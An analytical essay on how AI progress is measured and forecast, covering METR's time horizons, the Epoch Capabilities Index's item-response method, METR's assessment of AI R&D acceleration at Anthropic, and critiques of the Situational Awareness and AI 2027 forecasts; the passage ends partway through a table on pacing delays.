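The journalist Derek Thompson quoted Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, complaining of people "reading too much into the graph". Most of the over-reading is about what the chart implies for real jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. Real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project, and often nobody can say exactly what a good result is. MacKenzie asked whether missile tests were enough like actual use, and the same question applies to METR's tasks.

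METR has measured some of the difference between its tasks and real work. In 2025 it scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled difficult real work, and no model then available passed more than 30 per cent of the messier half. In later experiments, models performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. METR therefore doesn't infer from an eight-hour horizon that AI can do a day's work in an ordinary job. METR also can't tell from the chart how much AI speeds up research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined evidence inside the company.

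Training may widen the gap. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can mark. Kwa observes that to mark tasks automatically without overestimating real performance, a benchmark maker has to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for themselves, which is hard.

Internal company data suggest that models do much worse on real work than METR's chart implies. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its models did worse on the tasks its own employees gave them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the models' horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

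Naam's comparison uses horizons converted from scores on another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. A constant gap would fit METR's defence that only the level is uncertain. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish that this slower growth will last. If it does, the doubling time on METR's chart will be wrong for ordinary work, as well as the number of hours.

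In the November update, METR tried to measure some of what the old suite left out. In one exercise, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks call for judgement, and there were few of them, which makes forecasting difficult. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are harder to study "and especially to quantify".

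Models have improved at tasks that need judgement. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on a design exercise, when a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Those ratings aren't measured in hours, so nobody can yet say whether models' judgement is improving as fast as their performance on work that a program can mark.

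## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks in one number

METR's chart measures AI in hours, which anyone can understand, but most of its tasks are software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but these points, unlike hours, have no meaning on their own.

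*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Benchmarks saturate too fast to compare models released years apart, and a test hard enough for 2025 models would have given every 2019 model a score of zero, so the method combines many tests. Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its researchers are co-authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

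### How overlapping tests make one scale

Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Their solution is item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models linking a hidden trait to the answers people give. Each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Ho and colleagues replaced students with AI models. They also replaced questions with whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable. Their formula is

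score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard has a steep curve, so it separates models only within a narrow range of capability. Mixing easy and hard questions makes the curve shallower and widens that range.

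Suppose an older and a newer model have only one test in common.

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 50% | not taken |
| Newer model | not taken | 88% | 27% |

If every slope is 1, the formula rearranges to C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). With the middle test's difficulty set at 0, the models' scores on that test give the older model a capability of 0 and the newer one a capability of 2. The older model's 88 per cent on the easy test gives that test a difficulty of −2, and the newer model's 27 per cent on the hard test gives that test a difficulty of 3. With these values, the older model should score about 5 per cent on the hard test, and the newer one about 98 per cent on the easy test.

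These estimates all depend on the shared test. If the newer model had scored 73 per cent on it, its capability would be 1, the hard test's difficulty would be 2, and the older model's predicted score on the hard test would rise to 12 per cent.

Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of their table was empty. They adjusted 253 numbers (the capabilities, difficulties and slopes) until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI's current version also gives ranges, and in late 2025 it put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of about 152 to 158.

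### What goes in, and where zero is

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used, economically valuable and not yet saturated, and adds older ones to extend the scale downwards. The 2025 list included school mathematics, research mathematics, software repair, story writing and the computer game Factorio. Ho and colleagues concede that the list probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on people choosing between two answers, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

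A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included in the index. Some results come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to the tests they like to report. Capabilities estimated from those tests were 0.12 units higher than those estimated from other tests, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance.

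The formula leaves the scale's zero point and unit arbitrary. Its predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Neither choice affects whether progress has sped up, because changing the unit multiplies the slope of every trend line by the same factor.

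### One ability or several

One number is enough only if two models with the same index get about the same score on every benchmark. Aggregation hides any regular pattern in their differences.

The benchmarks largely agree. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Tests from different fields agreed nearly as well as tests from the same field, at 0.68 against 0.79. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Benchmarks can therefore correlate without measuring a single ability, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged 5 to 16.

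As a harder test, Ho and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The index accounted for 86 per cent of the variation, and its predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Some of that success comes from obvious differences in difficulty between benchmarks, since anyone could guess that most models do badly on research mathematics and well on an old test of common sense. Within single benchmarks that have more than 25 scores, the index accounts for 71 per cent of the variation on average, which is still impressive for one number per model.

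The index's prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two factors explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly the index, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding and weakness in vision and mathematics.

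The mix of tests therefore affects the ranking. Suppose two models take two equally difficult tests, one of coding and one of vision, both with a slope of 1. If one model scores 90 on coding and 50 on vision, and the other does the reverse, both get an index of 0.85. If the coding test is then split into two halves that count as separate benchmarks, with the difficulties unchanged, the model that is better at coding rises to 1.19 and the other falls to 0.55. That gap is more than a year's progress at the average pace, although neither model's answers have changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

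With dozens of benchmarks, one split matters far less. Across a hundred runs that each dropped a random set of benchmarks, the yearly rise at the frontier had a median of 0.54 units and mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. This is the best argument for pooling, because no single test controls the trend. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and its own index, which uses different benchmarks, across 118 model versions.

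The index also predicts METR's time horizons, which are not among its inputs, better than a typical single benchmark does. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The index and the time horizons both rise over time, which inflates the correlation between them, but the same is true for the single benchmarks.

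Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Brundage suggested a similar arrangement in 2015, with general ability at the top, fields in the middle and individual tasks at the bottom. The lower levels are more useful for choosing a model for a particular job.

### "Faster" depends on the scale

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues estimate the rate at 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

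In the table, an imaginary leading model starts at 1.00 and follows those two rates, with the break after two years. The other columns show the same models on different scales.

| Year | Index | Index with steps above 1.70 halved | Halved index, converted so that each 0.35 is a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 2.05 | 8 |
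| 4 | 3.08 | 2.39 | 16 |

The models are in the same order in every column. Progress speeds up once on the index, is almost linear on the halved index, and accelerates throughout on the doubling scale. We can't tell from benchmark scores alone which column is right, because each scale predicts exactly the same scores once the curves are adjusted to match it.

The altered curves would look contrived only for benchmarks that separate models on both sides of 1.70, because only those curves would have a kink. A hard benchmark that separates models only above 1.70 would get a steeper slope, and the method already lets every benchmark have its own slope. An easy benchmark that separates models only below 1.70 would not change. So the finding of a speed-up depends on the benchmarks that separate models on both sides, and on the assumption that their curves are smooth. Ho and colleagues also tried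 a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and it predicted hidden scores just as well as the original curve. The scores are evidently not precise enough to settle the shape.

Noise can also produce a false break. In simulations where progress was perfectly steady, Ho and colleagues' method still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it as an alarm that prompts a closer look. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked more closely using four measures and found a clear speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

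### What would make equal steps equal

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in the index from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not rise in step with it. Under the index's formula, equal steps multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. That describes only the odds on tests, so a reason to count the steps as equal progress has to come from outside the tests.

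One way to interpret the index's scale is by how long tasks take people. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results and then ties the difficulty scale to human completion time. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, and some forecasters convert one into the other. Read this way, equal steps on the index multiply task length by equal factors, and every doubt about METR's time estimates applies to the index too.

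Money would be another measure, if equal steps on the index brought equal increases in what customers will pay. A third could be training compute. The index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so a step could mean the gain from multiplying compute by a fixed factor while the algorithms stay the same. Whether progress appears to have sped up could depend on the measure, so a chart maker should name the one in use.

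### How much compute better algorithms save

Ho and colleagues used the link with compute to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They wrote a model's capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b stands for the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

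e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. Estimating k from all models at once lowers the estimate to 2.7, partly because that approach attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. Comparing pairs of models directly is even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year.

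In principle, how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The answer only requires knowing which models are equally capable, and that is the same on every scale that preserves their order. But the estimate does depend on the scale, because k comes from Llama models, many of them well behind the leaders. If a step among leading models should count for half as much as a step among the Llamas, the sixfold gain would become 2.4-fold.

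By the central estimate, algorithms added about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gained each year. That fits Kaplan's statement that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, but the estimate's range is too wide to be strong evidence for it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 the index was used as evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

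The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

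The comparison period starts almost exactly where Epoch AI found its earlier speed-up, so METR was measuring against a pace that was already fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks adding recent unreleased models rules out that explanation. Adding them also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

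Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise and weaken the finding. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, which would not weaken the finding.

A confidence interval around a ratio of slopes covers noise in the scores but not the choice of scale. On a scale that halved the steps between the newest models, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1. METR also used other evidence, including interviews and data on how staff use AI, which does not depend on the spacing of the scores.

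METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would be adding about 0.7 of the old pace and everything else about 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

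*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) used the result to examine a feedback loop in which a higher ECI yields more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which raises the ECI further. Davidson concluded that the first link was much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in the index had brought a large rise in labour. But whether a rise counts as moderate depends on the index's scale. If the recent steps on that scale were half as large, the first link would look twice as strong and the last link half as strong, while the loop as a whole would be unchanged. Davidson's broader conclusion, that an accelerating loop is more likely but far from certain, is therefore safer than the conclusions about the separate links.

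Outsiders can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave readers with the index, the part of the case most sensitive to choices of scale and tests.

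Those choices now matter for safety rules. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

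## Forecasts that extend the line: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

METR and Epoch AI end their charts at the newest model tested, but the two best-known recent AI forecasts continue the line to machines that can do an AI researcher's job. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), argues for its forecast directly. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), presents its forecast as a story with dated events. Enough has happened since to check a good part of both.

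### School years on a compute chart

Aschenbrenner plotted effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, against the year on a logarithmic scale. A model trained with twice the compute, using an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Aschenbrenner took each factor to be growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which makes effective compute grow about tenfold a year.

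In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in about four years. The trend would add roughly five more by the end of 2027. Alongside the curve, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* explains that, on this reasoning, an equal increase in compute should bring an equal jump in ability, and the jump after high school leads to models that outperform people with doctorates. Aschenbrenner called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do a researcher's work, "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

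Situational Awareness assigns school levels to models without measuring them. A critic writing for Lawfare called the high-schooler label the argument's first leap of faith, because everything else starts from it. GPT-4 wrote programs that few high-schoolers could write, yet as late as 2026 a leading model could barely read a clock face, which children learn to do in primary school. The label averages over these differences in ability, as Gould's mean weight averaged over differences in weight.

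The labels also suggest a direction, since a preschooler grows into an adult without anybody deciding it. According to the copy at Longterm Wiki, Aschenbrenner opened the chapter with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark that the models "just want to learn". Historians would recognise teleology in both the labels and the remark.

The labels "preschooler" and "high-schooler" also have no scale. If a preschooler is 4 and a high-schooler is 17, the jump could be counted as 13 years, which would make the next model a 30-year-old with a doctorate and some experience. It could also be counted as a factor of about four, which would make the next model 72. Compute figures provide no basis for choosing between the two.

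Still, the forecast did well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article listing predictions that have come true, including AI spending on the scale of the US defence budget and AI that beats people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. But some of this progress took less training compute than forecast. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so growth of half an order of magnitude a year implies about 10²⁷ by the autumn of 2026. According to Kaplan, most of that year's Claude models used less than a tenth of that.

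Better algorithms made up the difference. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold gain a year comes to about 2.7 orders of magnitude over those three and a half years. Compute adds at most 0.7, for a total of at most 3.4, close to the 3.5 that Aschenbrenner's trend implied. The algorithm estimate is too uncertain for the match to mean much, but it suggests that he was about right on the total and wrong about how it divided between compute and algorithms.

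Aschenbrenner gave no probabilities in the chapter summaries, and his language grew more certain, from calling AGI "strikingly plausible" to stating that progress "won't stop at human-level". He now invests on his forecast. His fund lost about $35 billion in July 2026 but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year through September. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, reports that Aschenbrenner's November letter to investors predicts three years of progress in 2027 alone.

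### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 it builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "one of many possible futures".

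*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the calculations for *AI 2027*. It started from the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80 per cent of the time, which was 15 minutes, and assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, that growth was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before.

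If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction d, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

months. However large n gets, the total never exceeds T/d, which here is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, as Stine's speed curve did in 1982. The table applies both curves from March 2025, leaving out the smaller adjustments for cost, company secrecy and AI's help with research.

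| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10 per cent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic's central figure) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years (Lifland's central figure) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 working years (top of Lifland's range) | November 2033 | August 2028 |

The choice of target moves the date by five years on the steady curve but by one year on the accelerating curve, so the date depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

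The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, defended that assumption in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, its reply to a pseudonymous physicist. It argued that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. This is a good argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards if AI surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun in 2025 or that 10 per cent is the right figure.

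Measurements since then fall between the two curves. Starting from one hour at 50 per cent success, the steady curve reaches about 22 hours by November 2026 and the accelerating curve about 48. METR reported about 40 hours, on new tasks. But the accelerating curve would by then be doubling every 2.5 months, and METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic did give probabilities. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80 per cent range from 2026 to beyond 2050. The story used 2027 because it was the most likely single year, which can be earlier than the median. For example, if the chances were 10 per cent for 2026, 18 for 2027, 14 for 2028 and 10 for 2029, with the rest spread over later years, 2027 would be the most likely year but the median would be 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this in November 2025, seven months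 after publication, when many readers had presumably already taken the title as the forecast.

The graph on the website was also wrong. The AI Futures Project drew it separately from the forecasting model and meant it to show each doubling of the horizon getting 15 per cent easier. A bug instead made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15 per cent easier, so the curve rose too steeply in 2025. Fixing the mistakes that titotal and another critic found in the model itself, and making some smaller changes, moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. The group paid each critic $500.

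### Behind schedule, then ahead of it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that overall progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The 80 per cent time horizon kept pace with a central run of the model but grew at only 66 per cent of the pace shown in the faulty graph.

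Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65 per cent by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over single predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84. To their credit, they preferred the lower figure, which made their own story look worse, and explained why. By August 2026, with more data, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

Their forecasts moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it modelled AI's help with research differently. In April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because of new METR results. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that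 forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then changed their minds after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from it that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

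Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Suppose they had been 90 per cent sure that the model was roughly right, and that the speed-up had a 50 per cent chance if it was wrong. The weights are then 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for a right model and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a wrong one, so the model is more likely wrong than right. They list possible reasons for the failure, but they also keep the runs that happen to match the new figure, and those runs have a median of February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, seem safer.

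"Ahead of schedule" also refers to one quantity, and the claim depends on Anthropic's internal index and on evidence that outsiders can't see. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of that index without trend lines and with different ones. A jump at the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well, so the size of the speed-up depends partly on the choice of trend line.

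Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings on whether AI is automating AI research, but disputes that automated research would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt this step, since it may require data from outside the laboratories. This is the strongest objection to the 2027 date for the most extreme capabilities, and METR's report has no evidence on it.

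### Horizons inside the companies

Naam argues that the forecasts already fail inside the companies. Extrapolating METR's chart gave 80 per cent horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

One of the three replies Naam answers is that Epoch AI's index, which the comparison converts into hours, is a poor measure for the purpose. The conversion surely adds error, but it would have to be wrong by five doublings to account for a 33-fold gap. Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with projections for the same models. It could matter for the ratios of 133 and 177, which Naam gets by comparing the two companies' horizons with the best model anywhere on 1 September.

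The third reply, that some real tasks are impossible, has more force than it seems to. If a share q of the tasks can't succeed, METR's formula becomes

p = (1 − q) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

With β at 0.86, the value that METR's 2025 results imply, the measured 80 per cent horizon falls by more than half if 10 per cent of the tasks are impossible. It falls to a fifth if 15 per cent are impossible, to about a thirty-third at 19 per cent, and to zero at 20 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but impossible tasks alone could produce a 33-fold gap. The 50 per cent horizon would settle whether they do, because it would fall by less than half if 19 per cent of the tasks were impossible. If the gap at 50 per cent is as large as the gap at 80 per cent, this explanation is wrong.

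Lifland and Jurkovic had also allowed for some of the difference. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, timed against the best people, but ten years on METR's kind of task, which is 20 times as long. A gap of 33 to 41 times is at most about one doubling larger, which would delay the forecast by a few months. The slower growth that Naam found on OpenAI's real work would delay it more if it continued.

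### The sceptics' curve

Forecasts of a slowdown deserve the same treatment. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The best models METR had measured as of June 2025 had horizons of somewhat over an hour and a half, so the curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours. The newest model in Ge and colleagues' data came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling a few days later, though with wide error bars, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached three times the ceiling in the week of their paper.

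Their curve fitted the past far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. Under their measure, a 20-minute miss on a recent model counts 400 times as much as a one-minute miss on an early one. Yet for a model with a two-second horizon, a one-minute miss is 30 times the horizon. Their fit therefore depended almost entirely on the latest few models, and any short stretch of the trend looks much like a straight line.

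Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their fit used only data they had already seen and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They also offered another model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. Each new technique takes over as the last one flattens, as Kurzweil held for computing, and growth stops if no further breakthrough comes. This model followed METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then fell below it, so it too ended well short of the 40 hours that METR reported in November.

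Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, ranked this paper first in a "hall of fame" of misjudged sigmoids in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The runners-up were forecasts that solar power would level off, which repeatedly proved wrong, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten. Alexander argues that every exponential ends, but not necessarily at the time someone analyses it.

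He proposes Lindy's Law as a default for people who don't understand a trend. They should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it continues for more than *x* further years is *a*/(*a* + *x*). If we date the AI trend from 2019, *a* is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

The answer depends on when the trend began, and picking that date means choosing a milestone. The seven-month doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025 has already ended, because growth sped up. The faster pace dates from about 2024, and the same rule gives a two-year-old trend an even chance of ending within two years. Alexander's examples are also all of people who predicted the end of a trend too early. Forecasts that extended a trend too far, such as the population hyperbola of 1960 and the Air Force's speed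 curve, would make a second list. Alexander does discuss the air speed record, and grants that it stopped rising partly because no country wanted to pay for anything faster.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of results. Professional forecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI researchers somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. This is good evidence against discounting AI forecasts as a general rule. But progress was unusually rapid in this period, so anyone inclined to predict fast progress would have scored well.

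### Essays about the inevitable

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead people about what they can change. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds the same moves in two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (unrelated to the book chapter on Kurzweil). Each man denies being a prophet and then prophesies. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits risks inside an optimistic story, and implies that his company is needed. Neither man describes futures in which AI develops at a different pace or under other institutions.

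Barkett read two texts closely and admits that this can't show how readers took them, or rule out imitation and market pressure as reasons the texts are alike. The essays are also a small sample of what either man has said. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) has since called for companies to improve their models more slowly, which is one of the futures that Barkett found missing. In the sequel he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He now treats the pace of AI development as open to discussion, and to a lesser extent where it leads.

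Critics of the technology can be just as deterministic. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points to Senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as an outside force acting on society. It also discusses Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard. The letter warned of a German atomic bomb and helped to start the American project, although Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one. Aschenbrenner compares today's AI researchers to Szilard. His Lawfare critic worried that if governments believe superintelligence is a few years away, they can justify nearly anything to get there first.

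### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the deterministic picture on other grounds. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, because people adopt a technology far more slowly than engineers improve it. Edgerton made much the same point about steam. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes their argument that safety rules already impose strong "speed limits" on high-consequence uses such as medical devices, and their prediction that adoption there will usually stay slow. It then gives a counterexample, a leading website that had just released an untested update.

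The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's revenue exceeded *AI 2027*'s forecast in the same year that the software benchmark fell short of it, so customers were paying before capability reached the forecast level. Much of the fastest growth was in coding tools, which don't need a regulator's approval. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which limits its claim of slow adoption to high-consequence tasks.

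The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with them is about AI improving itself, which it expects to begin within two to ten years. A company that builds a model can use it for research the same day, so slow adoption by hospitals does not affect that process. Delay would matter only if someone imposed it inside the AI companies.

### Six weeks and two or three days

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names Amodei and Kaplan among the signatories. According to the letter, companies don't slow down on their own because each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not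 to.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November Anthropic, acting alone, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran these steps through the AI Futures Project's model.

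| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while research continues | 2 to 3 days, until dangerous capabilities |
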